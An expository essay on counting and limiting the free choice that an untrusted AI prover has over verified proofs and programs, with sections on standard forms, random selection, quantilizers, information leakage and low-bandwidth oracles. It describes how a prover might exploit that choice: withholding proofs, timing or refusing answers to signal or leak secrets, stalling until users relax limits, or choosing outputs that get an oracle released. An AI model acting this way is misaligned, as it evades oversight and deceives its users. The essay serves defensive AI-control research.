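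A prover that writes its own specification can leave out the postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the system's 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The system's instructions did not require one, so the figure reflects its design more than the model's ability. For the three-bit function, omitting the postcondition would allow all 6,561 behaviours.

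Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible. Trivial specifications seem to be less common than incomplete ones. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures, of which 60 had a specification weaker than the reference and 4 had a trivial one.

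*SWE-Proof* (2026) goes further than fixed tests by having an auditor try to write a program that passes verification but that a reader of the request would call wrong. The full audit, which also looks for other faults, rejected a third to a half of the specifications that models wrote as a separate task, and almost two thirds when the models had to produce everything themselves. Specifications for software that people rely on can fail in the same way. *DafnyCert* cites earlier work that found ten specification bugs, each of which allowed an incorrect implementation to pass verification, in six verified Dafny systems.

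These studies measure how often specifications are too weak, but not how many bits each one leaves open. If a postcondition is a program, one could run it on every possible output for a given input and take the logarithm of the number it accepts, as with the three positions in the list with repeated 20s. Adding the results for several inputs gives a lower bound on the behavioural choice, if the prover can choose the output for each input independently.

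### Running time and memory

Specifications usually describe a program's inputs and outputs but not its running time or memory use. Xie and colleagues had to check these separately by submitting each program to the contest website, which enforces time and memory limits.

Differences in speed add to the behavioural choice for someone who only runs the program, while for someone who reads the code they are already part of the implementation choice. The function that must return the first largest element has only one correct behaviour, but it could be fast or slow on each of the eight lists. If a user can tell a fast run from a slow one, that gives 2⁸ = 256 patterns, or 8 bits, which is more than the 6.2 bits from ties. If the user could distinguish four speeds, the figure would be 16 bits. A time limit rules out very slow runs but still allows differences within the limit.

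### Counting programs that behave the same

The two parts add up exactly to the total only if every behaviour has the same number of programs. If each of the 72 functions had 1,000 programs within the length limit, there would be 72,000 programs, and the total would be 6.17 + 9.97 = 16.14 bits. If the function that returns the first position had 1,000 programs and the others had 10 each, there would be 1,710 programs, or 10.74 bits.

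Variable names, the order of independent definitions, and padding add implementation choice, as they do in proofs. Padding makes the choice grow linearly with the length limit. Programs can also do the same thing in more substantially different ways, and three methods from program synthesis and compiler design help count these alternatives.

Program synthesis automatically constructs programs from a specification or from examples. In 2011, Sumit Gulwani described the method behind Flash Fill, an Excel feature that learns text transformations from examples. The method stores the version space, which is the set of all programs that fit the examples, compactly by keeping only one copy of shared parts. Polozov and Gulwani generalized this approach in 2015 in the FlashMeta framework. Multiplying across parts and adding across alternatives gives the number of programs in such a structure, just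 as it does for tactic scripts.

A toy example shows how large these sets become. A user types "Ramanujan" next to "Srinivasa Ramanujan". Suppose a program builds the surname from pieces, each of which is either fixed text or a copy of the characters in the same positions of the input. The first letter can be fixed or copied. Each of the eight later letters can continue the current piece, start a new fixed piece or start a new copied piece. This gives 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122 programs, or 13.7 bits. The surname has only 45 possible pieces, each fixed or copied, so 90 stored expressions can represent all the programs.

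These programs agree on the example but not on other names. Each of the nine letters is either fixed or copied, so there are 2⁹ = 512 behaviours, or 9 bits. The behaviour that copies every letter has 256 programs, or 8 bits, because a program can start a new piece or not at each of the eight gaps between letters. A behaviour that alternates fixed and copied letters has only one program. A second example that differs from the first in all nine positions would leave only the behaviour that copies every letter, which would reduce the behavioural choice to 0 bits but leave 8 bits of implementation choice.

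An e-graph is a similar structure that stores expressions known to be equal. It groups them into classes, and the inputs to each operation are whole classes instead of particular expressions. Compilers use e-graphs to search for faster versions of a piece of code. For example, a program can add ten different numbers in any order and with any arrangement of brackets. For n numbers, the number of ways is

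(2n − 2)! / (n − 1)!,

which is 12 for three numbers and about 17.6 billion for ten. A program that adds ten numbers therefore has 34 bits of implementation choice in that one expression. An e-graph can represent all these versions with 1,023 classes and about 57,000 operations.

That count assumes exact whole-number arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so moving the brackets can change the result, and some of the 34 bits become behavioural choice. The count also depends on which rules the e-graph includes. Adding the rule x = x + 0 makes the number of expressions infinite, so the count then needs a length limit. The count omits any equivalence that does not follow from the rules, so it is a lower bound on the implementation choice.

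Sorting a few numbers is another task with many equivalent programs. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system, produced a machine-code routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. The researchers reported that a brute-force search had ruled out anything shorter. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, then presented a routine with 15 instructions and another, containing a loop, with 14. The human benchmark and these three routines alone give 2 bits of free choice under a limit of 18 instructions. Neri's routines also show that a count from an exhaustive search holds only for the instructions and kinds of program the search covers.

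It is easy to count all the solutions if the routine may only compare two positions and swap their contents if they are in the wrong order. With three positions there are three pairs to compare, so there are 3³ = 27 sequences of three comparisons. No shorter sequence sorts every list, and exactly six of the 27 do:

- Four compare each pair once, with the comparison of positions 1 and 3 coming first or second.
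- Two compare only neighbouring positions, either 1–2, 2–3, 1–2 or 2–3, 1–2, 2–3.

Even at the shortest possible length, six sequences sort every list, which gives 2.6 bits of choice. Of the 81 sequences with four comparisons, 36 sort every list. Allowing up to four comparisons therefore gives 42 sequences, or 5.4 bits, so one extra comparison more than doubles the number of bits.

### When a type determines the program

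In some small programming languages, a program's type can be a complete specification. A type states what kind of input a program takes and what kind of output it returns. The function `flip` takes a function of two arguments and returns one that accepts them in the opposite order. Its type is

(X → Y → Z) → (Y → X → Z),

where X, Y and Z can be any types. The program has no way to make a Z except by calling the function it receives. That call needs an X and a Y, and the program has only one of each. It therefore has no choice, and the type leaves 0 bits if programs that behave the same count as one.

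Scherer and Rémy (2015), in *Which simple types have a unique inhabitant?*, note that most types in real programs leave more than one option. They find it rather dull to write a program for a type with only one option, because there are no meaningful choices to make. A program of type X → X → X can return its first or its second argument, which is 1 bit of choice. If both arguments and the result are Booleans, there are 2⁴ = 16 functions, or 4 bits.

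Scherer and Rémy give an algorithm that takes a type and returns no program, one program, or two programs that behave differently. It works for the simply typed lambda calculus with functions, pairs and sums, a basic language without loops or recursion. A sum is a type whose values take one of two forms, such as true or false.

When a value can take more than one form, the algorithm checks its form only once, as soon as the program can obtain the value. Otherwise a program could repeat the check any number of times, and removing duplicates from a list of programs would not work because the list might contain infinitely many versions of the same program. The algorithm also has to stop when a type allows endless repetition. Scherer and Rémy prove that keeping at most n variables of each type is enough to find n different programs, if that many exist. The algorithm therefore needs to keep only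 two variables of each type to find out whether a type leaves any choice.

*Deciding equivalence with sums and the empty type* (2016) extends the language with a type that has no values. It proves that two programs are equal under the language's standard equations if and only if they behave the same inside every larger program, and that a computer can decide whether they are equal.

Shepherd, Kammar and Polgreen (2026), in *NSynC*, use a similar language, without the empty type, to search for programs that fit given examples. Earlier normal forms for this language could still contain duplicates. For example, "a and b" had two:

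- if a then (if b then true else false) else false
- if b then (if a then true else false) else false

Shepherd and colleagues keep only one of these versions by fixing the order in which a program must check its values. They prove that every program then has exactly one normal form and that two programs behave the same if and only if their normal forms are identical. In this language, a reader who sees only a program's normal form therefore cannot tell which of the equivalent implementations the programmer chose.

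The type of the three-bit function has 6,561 normal forms, one for each behaviour. The specification that accepts any largest element when there is a tie allows 72 of them. Requiring the first largest element leaves only one program, so there are 0 bits of free choice.

However, a fixed order can make programs longer. Shepherd and colleagues tested their method on 166 randomly generated tasks. It was about nine times as fast on average as an older method on the 104 tasks that both solved. The older method solved another 37 that theirs did not, because the fixed order sometimes adds branches that the examples don't cover. The unique normal form of a valid program might therefore exceed a tight length limit.

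Other restrictions can have a similar effect. *Principal Types as Partial Involutions* (Honsell, Lenisa and Scagnetto, 2024) proves that if a program uses each variable at most once, its most general type corresponds exactly to its meaning in one mathematical model of computation.

These results do not apply to ordinary programming languages. Scherer and Rémy point out that allowing programs to run forever is enough to destroy uniqueness, since an endless loop can have any type. Lean avoids this problem by requiring ordinary functions to terminate, but it has numbers and recursion, which these small languages lack.

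### Why the general case allows only bounds

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, even if both always terminate. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

For any program P, we can write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q always terminates because it runs P for at most n steps. If P never stops, Q returns 0 for every n, just like a program that always returns 0. If P does stop, Q returns 1 for every large enough n. Deciding whether Q is equivalent to the program that always returns 0 would therefore reveal whether P ever stops.

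This makes it impossible in general to calculate how much of a program's free choice is behavioural and how much is implementation choice. The total can still be calculated, because a checker can decide whether each text up to the length limit is a valid program with a valid proof. The split is also known when the specification fixes the behaviour completely, since all programs that meet it are then equivalent and all of the code's free choice is implementation choice.

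For other specifications, tests and proofs can narrow the range. Two programs behave differently if they give different outputs on even one input, so 1,000 programs that tests distinguish from one another establish at least about 10 bits of behavioural choice. A proof that two programs agree on every input puts them in the same group. If 1,000 different programs are proved to behave the same, there are at least about 10 bits of implementation choice for that behaviour. Some pairs will have no known input that separates them and no known proof that they are equivalent. For a reader who sees the code, the safe estimate counts these programs as different. The length limit still provides an upper bound.

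When there are few possible inputs, we can check whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every input, as with the eight lists of three bits. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so testing them all is infeasible, although equivalence is still decidable in principle.

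## Reducing the choice: standard forms, shortest proofs and random selection

A user who cannot control what a prover writes can still control what anyone reads. Suppose trusted software applies a fixed transformation f to every valid output, and the reader receives only the result. Each output gives exactly one result, so there are at most as many results as outputs:

|f(V(T, n))| ≤ |V(T, n)|.

The free choice therefore cannot increase. It falls by 3 bits if f always turns eight different outputs into the same result, and stays the same if f never merges any outputs.

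The user must fix the transformation in advance, because a prover that could pick among several versions of the software would gain choice. A checker must then test the transformed file, in case the software has broken the proof. If the software returns the original text whenever a step fails, each text that causes a failure counts as a separate result. Rejecting these texts avoids the problem but also excludes some honest proofs.

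### Names, order and unused steps

Much of the necessary software for Lean already exists. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a free online service with 14 tools for Lean files. One tool renames a declaration and updates every reference to it. Another writes out abbreviated names and special notation in full. A third combines several files, keeps one copy of duplicate declarations, and puts each declaration after those it depends on. A fourth repeatedly deletes unused tactics and claims until nothing changes.

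Xin and colleagues built these tools for AI agents and training data, so the tools would need some changes to produce a standard form. Names and order are particularly hard to standardize because the usual method for each depends on the other. One solution is to name each lemma after a fingerprint of its statement, which AXLE already computes. Once the software has standardized the definitions that the statements mention, the fingerprints no longer depend on the names the prover chose, and sorting by fingerprint puts the lemmas in a standard order.

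The 208 scripts for a ≤ c + 1 show what each step removes.

| Step, applied after those above it | Scripts left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 7.7 |
| Standardize names | 34 | 5.1 |
| Fix the order of independent claims | 28 | 4.8 |
| Delete unused claims | 14 | 3.8 |
| Write claims used once in place | 8 | 3 |

The last eight scripts differ in their argument or their tactics, which none of these steps changes.

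Standardizing a file removes its comments, descriptive names and arrangement, which help people read it. A trusted person can write new names and comments, but that takes work. The removal doesn't affect software that only needs to cite the theorem.

### What LeanPolish removes

LeanPolish, a program Bourigault released in September 2026, also replaces tactics and merges repeated claims. In one pass, it removed 19.7% of the tokens from AI-written proofs of miniF2F problems and 6.1% from 19 AI-written PutnamBench proofs. Running it until nothing changed raised the PutnamBench figure to 16.1%. On a sample of Mathlib, whose reviewers had already tidied the proofs, one pass removed only 0.27%.

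These percentages measure how untidy the proofs were, not how many bits of choice the program removed. The remaining free choice depends on every valid proof that could remain after the clean-up, including proofs written with knowledge of its rules. Bourigault does not claim that the cleaned-up proofs are as short as possible.

LeanPolish also preserves some of the author's choices by design. It tries only tactics shorter than the original, and it usually keeps commands in which the author names a lemma. This makes the proofs easier to maintain, but a program meant to reduce free choice should ignore the original tactic. It could try a fixed list of tactics on each goal and use the first one that works, so that the result would be the same however the author closed that goal.

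For a ≤ c + 1, using `omega` for every intermediate step and replacing `lia` with it would leave three of the eight scripts, or 1.6 bits of choice. Trying `omega` on the whole theorem first would leave only one script, but the user would not have needed the prover. For harder theorems, automation can standardize only the small steps.

LeanPolish also gives slow tactics five seconds, so its results can depend on how busy the computer is. Two ways of scheduling the work on the same 12 files produced 142 and 125 accepted edits. A prover that can make a step slow could therefore influence which edits succeed. Limiting computation steps instead of time would prevent this.

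### Rewriting by another AI

Language models can shorten some proofs far more than fixed rules can, as ProofOptimizer and Lean Refactor did. But using an untrusted rewriter replaces the prover's free choice with the rewriter's, which may be just as large. The kernel confirms only that the new proof is valid, so the rewriter could have returned any other valid proof within the length limit.

Training a model to rewrite whole proofs does not always shorten them more than fixed rules do. Bourigault's trained model removed 5.5% of the tokens from the 19 PutnamBench proofs, compared with 2.8% before training, but LeanPolish's fixed rules removed more.

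A rewriter restricted to deleting lines still has 20 bits of choice if it can independently keep or delete each of 20 unnecessary lines. If trusted software then deletes any of those lines that remain, all 2²⁰ versions become identical, which removes those 20 bits.

### Why removing every intermediate claim is no general cure

Removing all intermediate claims would merge proofs that organize the same reasoning differently. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that these claims can always be removed in standard systems of logic, but the resulting proof can be enormous.

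Aryal explains that removing a claim never makes a proof longer if the proof uses that claim at most once. If the proof uses the claim several times, the software must copy the claim's own proof to each place, which can make the whole proof longer.

The copies multiply when claims depend on one another. Suppose a proof has 300 claims, each claim after the first uses the previous one twice, and the theorem uses the last one twice. If each use of a claim is replaced by its proof, the first claim's proof appears 2³⁰⁰ times, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶). Aryal found that some Mathlib proofs with hundreds of nested claims would become 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger if expanded this way.

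In the worst cases, the growth can exceed a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, as Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed around 1980. Such towers start 2, 4, 16, 65,536, where each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The next number, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, has 19,729 digits. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) constructs proofs for which the height of the tower almost equals the depth of the most complex intermediate claim (how many layers of logical symbols it has). This nearly matches the known upper limit.

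His examples assume that some property holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. The theorem is that the property holds for some enormous number. Without intermediate claims, a proof must apply the second assumption once for every number along the way. A proof can instead first show that the property still holds after adding 2ˣ, then use that intermediate claim to prove one about even larger jumps, and so on.

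Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, gave an example whose proof, as Aryal recounts, takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Boolos concluded that we can do without lemmas only in principle.

Most real proofs are far from these extremes. In every collection Aryal studied, reusing the author's own claims could halve the size of at most 2.3% of proofs. Software could therefore remove every claim from most proofs and reject the few that become too large. But this might not merge many proofs, since Nikolaou found that normal forms in Lean merged only renamed copies.

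Aryal's method for measuring these proofs suggests a more practical standard form. His software replaces each claim with its proof but stores every distinct part only once. The result is usually the same whether the author named a part, repeated it or wrote it in place. For example, Mathlib contains a proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, a table of 64 integers, has determinant 1. Without intermediate claims, this proof has 561,653 steps, but only 8,156 are distinct. Of the roughly 254,000 Mathlib proofs, only ten exceeded his limit of 200,000 distinct parts.

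This standard form does not remove every difference between proofs. In 0.8% of Mathlib's proofs and 1.9% of OpenAI's, replacing a claim with its proof creates a new step that could be simplified, but his software does not simplify it. The form also merges only identical parts, so proofs that use different arguments remain distinct. A list of several thousand numbered parts also gives a human reader little idea of which ones matter.

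### The shortest proof, first in alphabetical order

A stricter rule is to accept only the shortest valid proof or, if several are equally short, the first alphabetically. Exactly one text qualifies, so the free choice is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the task is to supply a number above 37, the rule selects 38. For the three-statement resolution example, it selects one of the 16 shortest proofs.

The rule is hard to enforce because a checker can quickly confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is the shortest. Confirming that requires ruling out every shorter text and every earlier text of the same length, and an 800-character proof can have about 2⁵²⁵⁶ of them.

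In a letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel raised the question of how hard it is to find short proofs. Later results concern NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. As with #P, such a method is unlikely to exist.

Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues (2000), in *Minimum Propositional Proof Length is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate*, proved that approximating the length of the shortest proof within any constant factor, such as two or a hundred, is NP-hard. No fast method can always find a proof that short unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The result holds for resolution and almost all other natural systems of propositional logic. It also holds if the method starts from a valid proof and only has to shorten it, as when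 a user has received a proof from an AI.

Alekhnovich and colleagues start from a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. It is hard to find, or even estimate well, the smallest number of inputs that must be on for the output to be on. In the circuit "(a and b) or c", the answer is one, because c is enough. They turn each circuit into a set of contradictory statements. A proof of the contradiction must in effect switch on enough inputs, and the statements are built so that each input takes a large number of steps, m. If the circuit needs k inputs, the shortest proof has about k × m steps. A good estimate of that proof's length would therefore give a good estimate of k, so the length is hard to estimate too.

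*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* shows that the gap can be much wider for resolution. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose shortest proofs are not much longer than the formulas from formulas whose shortest proofs are almost exponentially long. For a formula of size r in the second group, the shortest proof can have more than about 2^√r lines, which is roughly 2¹⁰⁰ lines if r is 10,000.

These theorems concern the hardest formulas, so the shortest proof of a particular theorem may still be easy to find. They are about propositional logic, but Lean proofs can include propositional reasoning, so the theorems give little reason to expect a general method for finding shortest proofs in Lean.

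In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano first proposed using untrusted AIs to find this proof, though he later concluded that the scheme does not work.

A user can still enforce a weaker version of the shortest-proof requirement by asking several provers for short proofs and rejecting any longer than the shortest one submitted. This lowers the length limit, but provers can still choose among all valid proofs of that length or less. If all the provers hold back their shortest proofs, the limit will be higher than it needs to be.

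The strict rule is also practical for small parts of a proof. When LeanPolish tries every tactic on its menu at a goal, it chooses the shortest allowed one that works, breaking ties by menu order. According to Bourigault, this takes only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as stopping at the first success. If the software applied the rule regardless of what the prover had written, it would remove the choice of tactic for every goal that the menu can close.

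The shortest proof may not be the most useful one, because it will tend to use one-letter names and powerful automation rather than steps that explain the argument. If a user accepts only a proof known to be the shortest, they will get no proof for most hard theorems.

### Random selection among valid proofs

Trusted software can also pick a valid proof at random, with every proof equally likely. The number of possible outputs stays the same, but the prover has 0 bits of choice because it no longer decides which proof the reader receives.

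Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, showed how to select a solution by counting. The method builds a proof one bit at a time. Suppose that a theorem has eight valid proofs, six of which begin with 0. The software then chooses 0 as the first bit with probability 6/8. If two of those six continue with another 0, it chooses 0 again with probability 2/6. If the two proofs that remain differ in the third bit, it picks either value with probability 1/2. The probability of ending with a particular one of them is

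6/8 × 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/8,

and the same calculation gives 1/8 for each of the other proofs. With approximate counts, the probabilities are almost equal.

Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, found a way to give every valid proof exactly the same probability of being selected without counting all the proofs. A random function sorts the valid proofs into groups, none larger than a known limit. Suppose there are 20 groups and the limit is 100 proofs. The software picks a group at random, lists its proofs, and draws a number from 1 to 100. If the group has 60 proofs and the number is 37, the software delivers the 37th proof. If the number is 73, it delivers nothing and starts again. In each attempt, every proof has a 1/20 × 1/100 = 1/2,000 probability of being delivered, whatever the size of its group.

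Both methods need a solver that can find valid proofs, and Bellare and colleagues point out that any method would. In *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, Delannoy and Meel (2022) tested the two on 562 propositional formulas, with an hour for each. The 1998 method ran out of time on all of them and the 1986 method on 544. Their own method worked on all 562. It estimates the number of solutions once, then applies random conditions, and guarantees that each solution's probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of the uniform probability. If ε is 0.1, no proof is more than 1.1 times as likely as it would be under uniform selection, which gives any proof an advantage of at most 0.14 bits.

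For ordinary Lean proofs, the formula would be too large for these solvers, as it was for counting. An AI prover could do the search instead, but it might selectively withhold proofs. Even if it could only block a proof after the draw, it would have a choice between two outcomes, or 1 bit. If each refusal leads to a new draw, up to 16 draws in total, the prover can make a given proof up to 16 times as likely, which amounts to 4 bits.

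A user could reduce the choice by requiring the proof to meet random parity conditions. Twenty conditions would remove about 20 bits, but a prover that generates proofs and tests them would have to do about a million times as much work.

Another partial remedy is to collect one proof from each of 16 provers and pick one at random, so that each prover has only a 1/16 chance of having its proof read. Collecting 16 proofs from the same prover would not help, because it could choose all of them to serve the same purpose.

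A uniformly random proof would also be unpleasant to read. Longer proofs can include filler in more ways, so most valid proofs are close to the length limit. In the earlier example with p and two copies of "p implies p", the shortest proof cites p directly. With a limit of 1,000 applications, half of all valid proofs use exactly 1,000 and 99.9% use at least 991. Standardizing the proofs before the draw, or setting a low length limit, would make the result more readable.

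### Keeping only the verdict

The simplest way to remove nearly all the choice is to discard the proof after checking it. The reader then learns only whether the prover supplied a valid proof in time. Because a prover can always fail on purpose, there are two possible outcomes, or 1 bit of choice. If the statement has no valid proof, failure is the only possible outcome and the prover has 0 bits.

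When the user gets the reply must not depend on the prover. If the prover could deliver a proof in any of 600 seconds and the user saw the result immediately, there would be 601 possible outcomes including "no", or 9.2 bits. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* suggests accepting proofs for ten minutes and always reporting the result at the end. Error messages and partial results would also add outcomes, so the user should not see them.

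A verdict is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. Other Lean proofs can also cite the theorem, since they depend on its statement, not its proof. One of AXLE's tools replaces each proof in a file with the placeholder `sorry` and leaves the statements intact. The user would first have to remove any lemmas that the prover added, because the prover chose their statements too.

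But the reader does not learn why the theorem is true, and the new ideas in a proof are often worth more than the theorem. Independent checking also becomes harder, though an archive could keep the original file for other proof checkers, as long as no person or AI reads it.

The user of a verified program needs the program as well as the verdict, so discarding the proof removes the choices made in it but leaves the choice of program. If the code stays hidden and the program runs in a fixed time, only its behaviour matters. When an input has few possible outputs, trusted software can test them in a fixed order and return the first that meets the specification. For the function that finds a largest element in a list of three bits, this reduces the behavioural choice from 6.2 bits to 0, but the software then solves the problem without the prover's program. When there are too many outputs to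 test, the user has to tighten the specification or accept the remaining choice.

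## From bits to a limit on influence per answer

Standard forms and length limits reduce free choice but rarely remove it. If b bits remain, the prover can make a bad effect at most 2^b times as likely as it would be with a random valid answer. A bad effect is anything the user does not want the answer to cause, such as misleading a person who studies the proof or giving an unwanted trait to an AI model that trains on it.

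### The best of 2ᵏ options

Suppose a prover can choose among 2ᵏ valid outputs, and each has the bad effect with probability p. The prover can cause the effect only if at least one of the outputs has it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

chance of the bad effect ≤ 2ᵏ × p.

This allows for a prover that knows what every output would do and always picks a bad one if there is one. The outputs need not be independent, but if they are, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(2ᵏ). The table gives both figures for an effect that one random output in a billion would have.

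| Free choice | Options | Limit (2ᵏ × p) | Chance if the options are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | one in a billion | one in a billion |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | one in a million | one in a million |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 25 bits | 33.6 million | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | over 100% | 66% |
| 33 bits | 8.6 billion | over 100% | 99.98% |

The limit becomes useless once k reaches log₂(1/p), which is 29.9 bits here. To keep the chance below a target t, k must be at most log₂(t/p).

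The limit assumes that nobody has selected the options for their effect. If one in a billion of a theorem's 2¹⁰⁰ valid proofs is bad and the prover may deliver any of them, it can certainly deliver a bad one. The limit helps when trusted software has cut the options down to far fewer than 1/p without regard to what they do. The software can use either a random rule or a fixed standard form. With a fixed form, p expresses the user's uncertainty about the proofs that remain.

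The forum post *How to safely use an optimizer* analyses a random rule for accepting outputs. A random hash function gives each output a number from 1 to m, and the software accepts only outputs with one particular number. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ outputs are valid and 2⁶⁰ of those are dangerous, so p is 2⁻⁴⁰. If m is 2⁸⁰, about 2²⁰ valid outputs remain. The chance that any dangerous output is among them is at most 2⁶⁰/2⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The formula 2ᵏ × p gives the same result. The post acknowledges that it is unclear how to choose m in practice, since the user doesn't know how many outputs are valid or how many of those are dangerous.

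Testing alone can't establish a very small p. If 1,000 random valid outputs are all harmless, the user can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%, which makes the limit useful only up to 8 bits. Confirming that p is below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion harmless samples. For a figure that small, the user needs an argument, for example that the harm requires a long and very specific text.

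### Quantilizers

The factor 2ᵏ also appears in a proposal for making AI agents safer. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose a harmful one because the score leaves something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top share q. Taylor showed that if a quantilizer picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

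Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that keeping only the top share q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If q is 2⁻ᵏ, this factor is 2ᵏ, so a 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to 3.3 bits of choice and a 0.01-quantilizer to 6.6 bits.

The same limit applies to a prover that picks from 2ᵏ random valid outputs, because it can deliver only an output that was drawn. The limit therefore covers the average amount of damage as well as the probability of harm. If a random valid output does $1 of damage on average, and no output does negative damage, the prover can do at most $2ᵏ of damage on average.

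The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized a flawed score. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, they did clearly better on one task and somewhat worse on the other two. For proofs, a uniform distribution is a poor base because most valid proofs are full of filler, so their effects are of little use for predicting those of normal proofs.

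A gate that limits code length provides a more natural base. If the gate accepts only proofs of at most L bits under a public language model, the model gives each accepted proof a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, so no prover can make an accepted proof more than 2ᴸ times as likely as the model would.

### What a reader can learn

Quantitative information flow applies the same factor to secrets. Suppose the prover has seen a random 64-bit password, and a reader of the proof gets one guess at it. The reader's chance of guessing correctly is 2⁻⁶⁴ before reading the proof and at most 2⁻⁵⁴ after reading it, if the proof has 10 bits of free choice. Min-entropy capacity (min-capacity for short), a measure that grew out of Smith's work, is an upper bound on this improvement in bits.

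The min-capacity is the logarithm of a sum over all possible outputs, in which each output contributes the highest probability with which any secret leads to it. In a deterministic system each of these probabilities is 1, so the sum is the number of possible outputs. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* proves that this also holds for exchanges with many rounds, provided the count assumes the observer asks the most revealing questions possible. The limit also covers secrets that are only related to what the prover bases its choice on.

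Random errors reduce the capacity. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives the example of a yes-or-no signal that arrives correctly 90% of the time. Its min-capacity is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85 bits, compared with 1 bit if the signal always arrived correctly.

### Adding up answers, refusals and delays

If each of q questions has at most 2ᵏ possible answers, there are at most 2^(qk) sequences of answers, so the total free choice is at most qk bits. This bound holds even if the user bases each question on earlier answers, because each question still has at most 2ᵏ possible answers.

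Min-capacities add up in a similar way. Kawamoto and colleagues report that the combined min-capacity of independent channels equals the sum of their min-capacities when each channel has its own secret, and is at most that sum when they share one. For example, sending the same yes-or-no secret twice through the 90% channel gives the same 0.85 bits as sending it once.

Measuring leaks one answer at a time can mislead if the answers depend on each other. In another of their examples, one output is a random bit, and the other indicates whether that bit matches a secret bit. Neither output alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it, so two leaks of 0 bits combine into a leak of 1 bit. Counting possible outputs avoids this underestimate, because two outputs with two possible values each allow up to 2 bits in total.

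The risk from several answers depends on whether they can combine to produce a bad effect. Suppose a prover gives three answers, each with 10 bits of free choice. If a single answer must produce the effect, and one random answer in a billion does, the chance is at most 3 × 2¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹, or about three in a million. If the three answers can produce it together, and one random set of three in a billion does, the limit is 2³⁰ × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds 100%.

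A refusal is one more possible outcome, which adds little if the prover already has 1,024 proofs to choose from. But refusals add up over many problems. A prover able to settle all 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open*, the benchmark of integer sequences, could choose which ones to leave unsolved, and that choice contains 492 bits even if the user discards every proof.

Being able to choose when to deliver a proof multiplies a prover's options. A prover that can deliver any of 1,024 proofs in any of 600 seconds, or refuse, has 614,401 possible outcomes, or 19.2 bits. For an effect with p of one in a billion, this raises the limit from 0.0001% to 0.06%. If the user receives ten proofs in whatever order the prover finishes them, the order can add as much as 21.8 bits. Releasing all results together, in a fixed order and at a fixed time, removes the choice of both timing and order.

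*How to safely use an optimizer* warns that an AI might also withhold an answer until the user relaxes the limit by accepting a weaker random rule. In the example with 2⁶⁰ dangerous outputs, lowering m from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁰ would leave about 2⁴⁰ valid outputs, of which on average one would be dangerous. To avoid this, the user can decide in advance how to respond to a refusal.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

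Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their low-bandwidth oracle for an AI of unlimited intelligence. In their model, the oracle chooses one output from a set. At least one of those outputs would lead people to release the oracle, and the oracle values release above any other reward. An ordinary oracle would choose such an output, so a low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list that the user has made sure contains none.

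The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no", which gives 1 bit. A list of 32 answers gives 5 bits, and the earlier list of a thousand companies gives about 10. If the oracle may also leave its answer blank, the blank counts as another item on the list. For more general answers, the researchers suggest estimating the size of the smallest dangerous message and allowing only shorter messages.

Someone can read a list of 32 or even 1,000 answers and remove any that look dangerous, so the list's safety need not depend on estimating p. Nobody can check 2¹⁰⁰ proofs this way, but proofs have the advantage that their correctness does not depend on how people react to them. By contrast, if an oracle predicts that a company's shares will rise, investors may buy them and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer would not change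 which answer is best.

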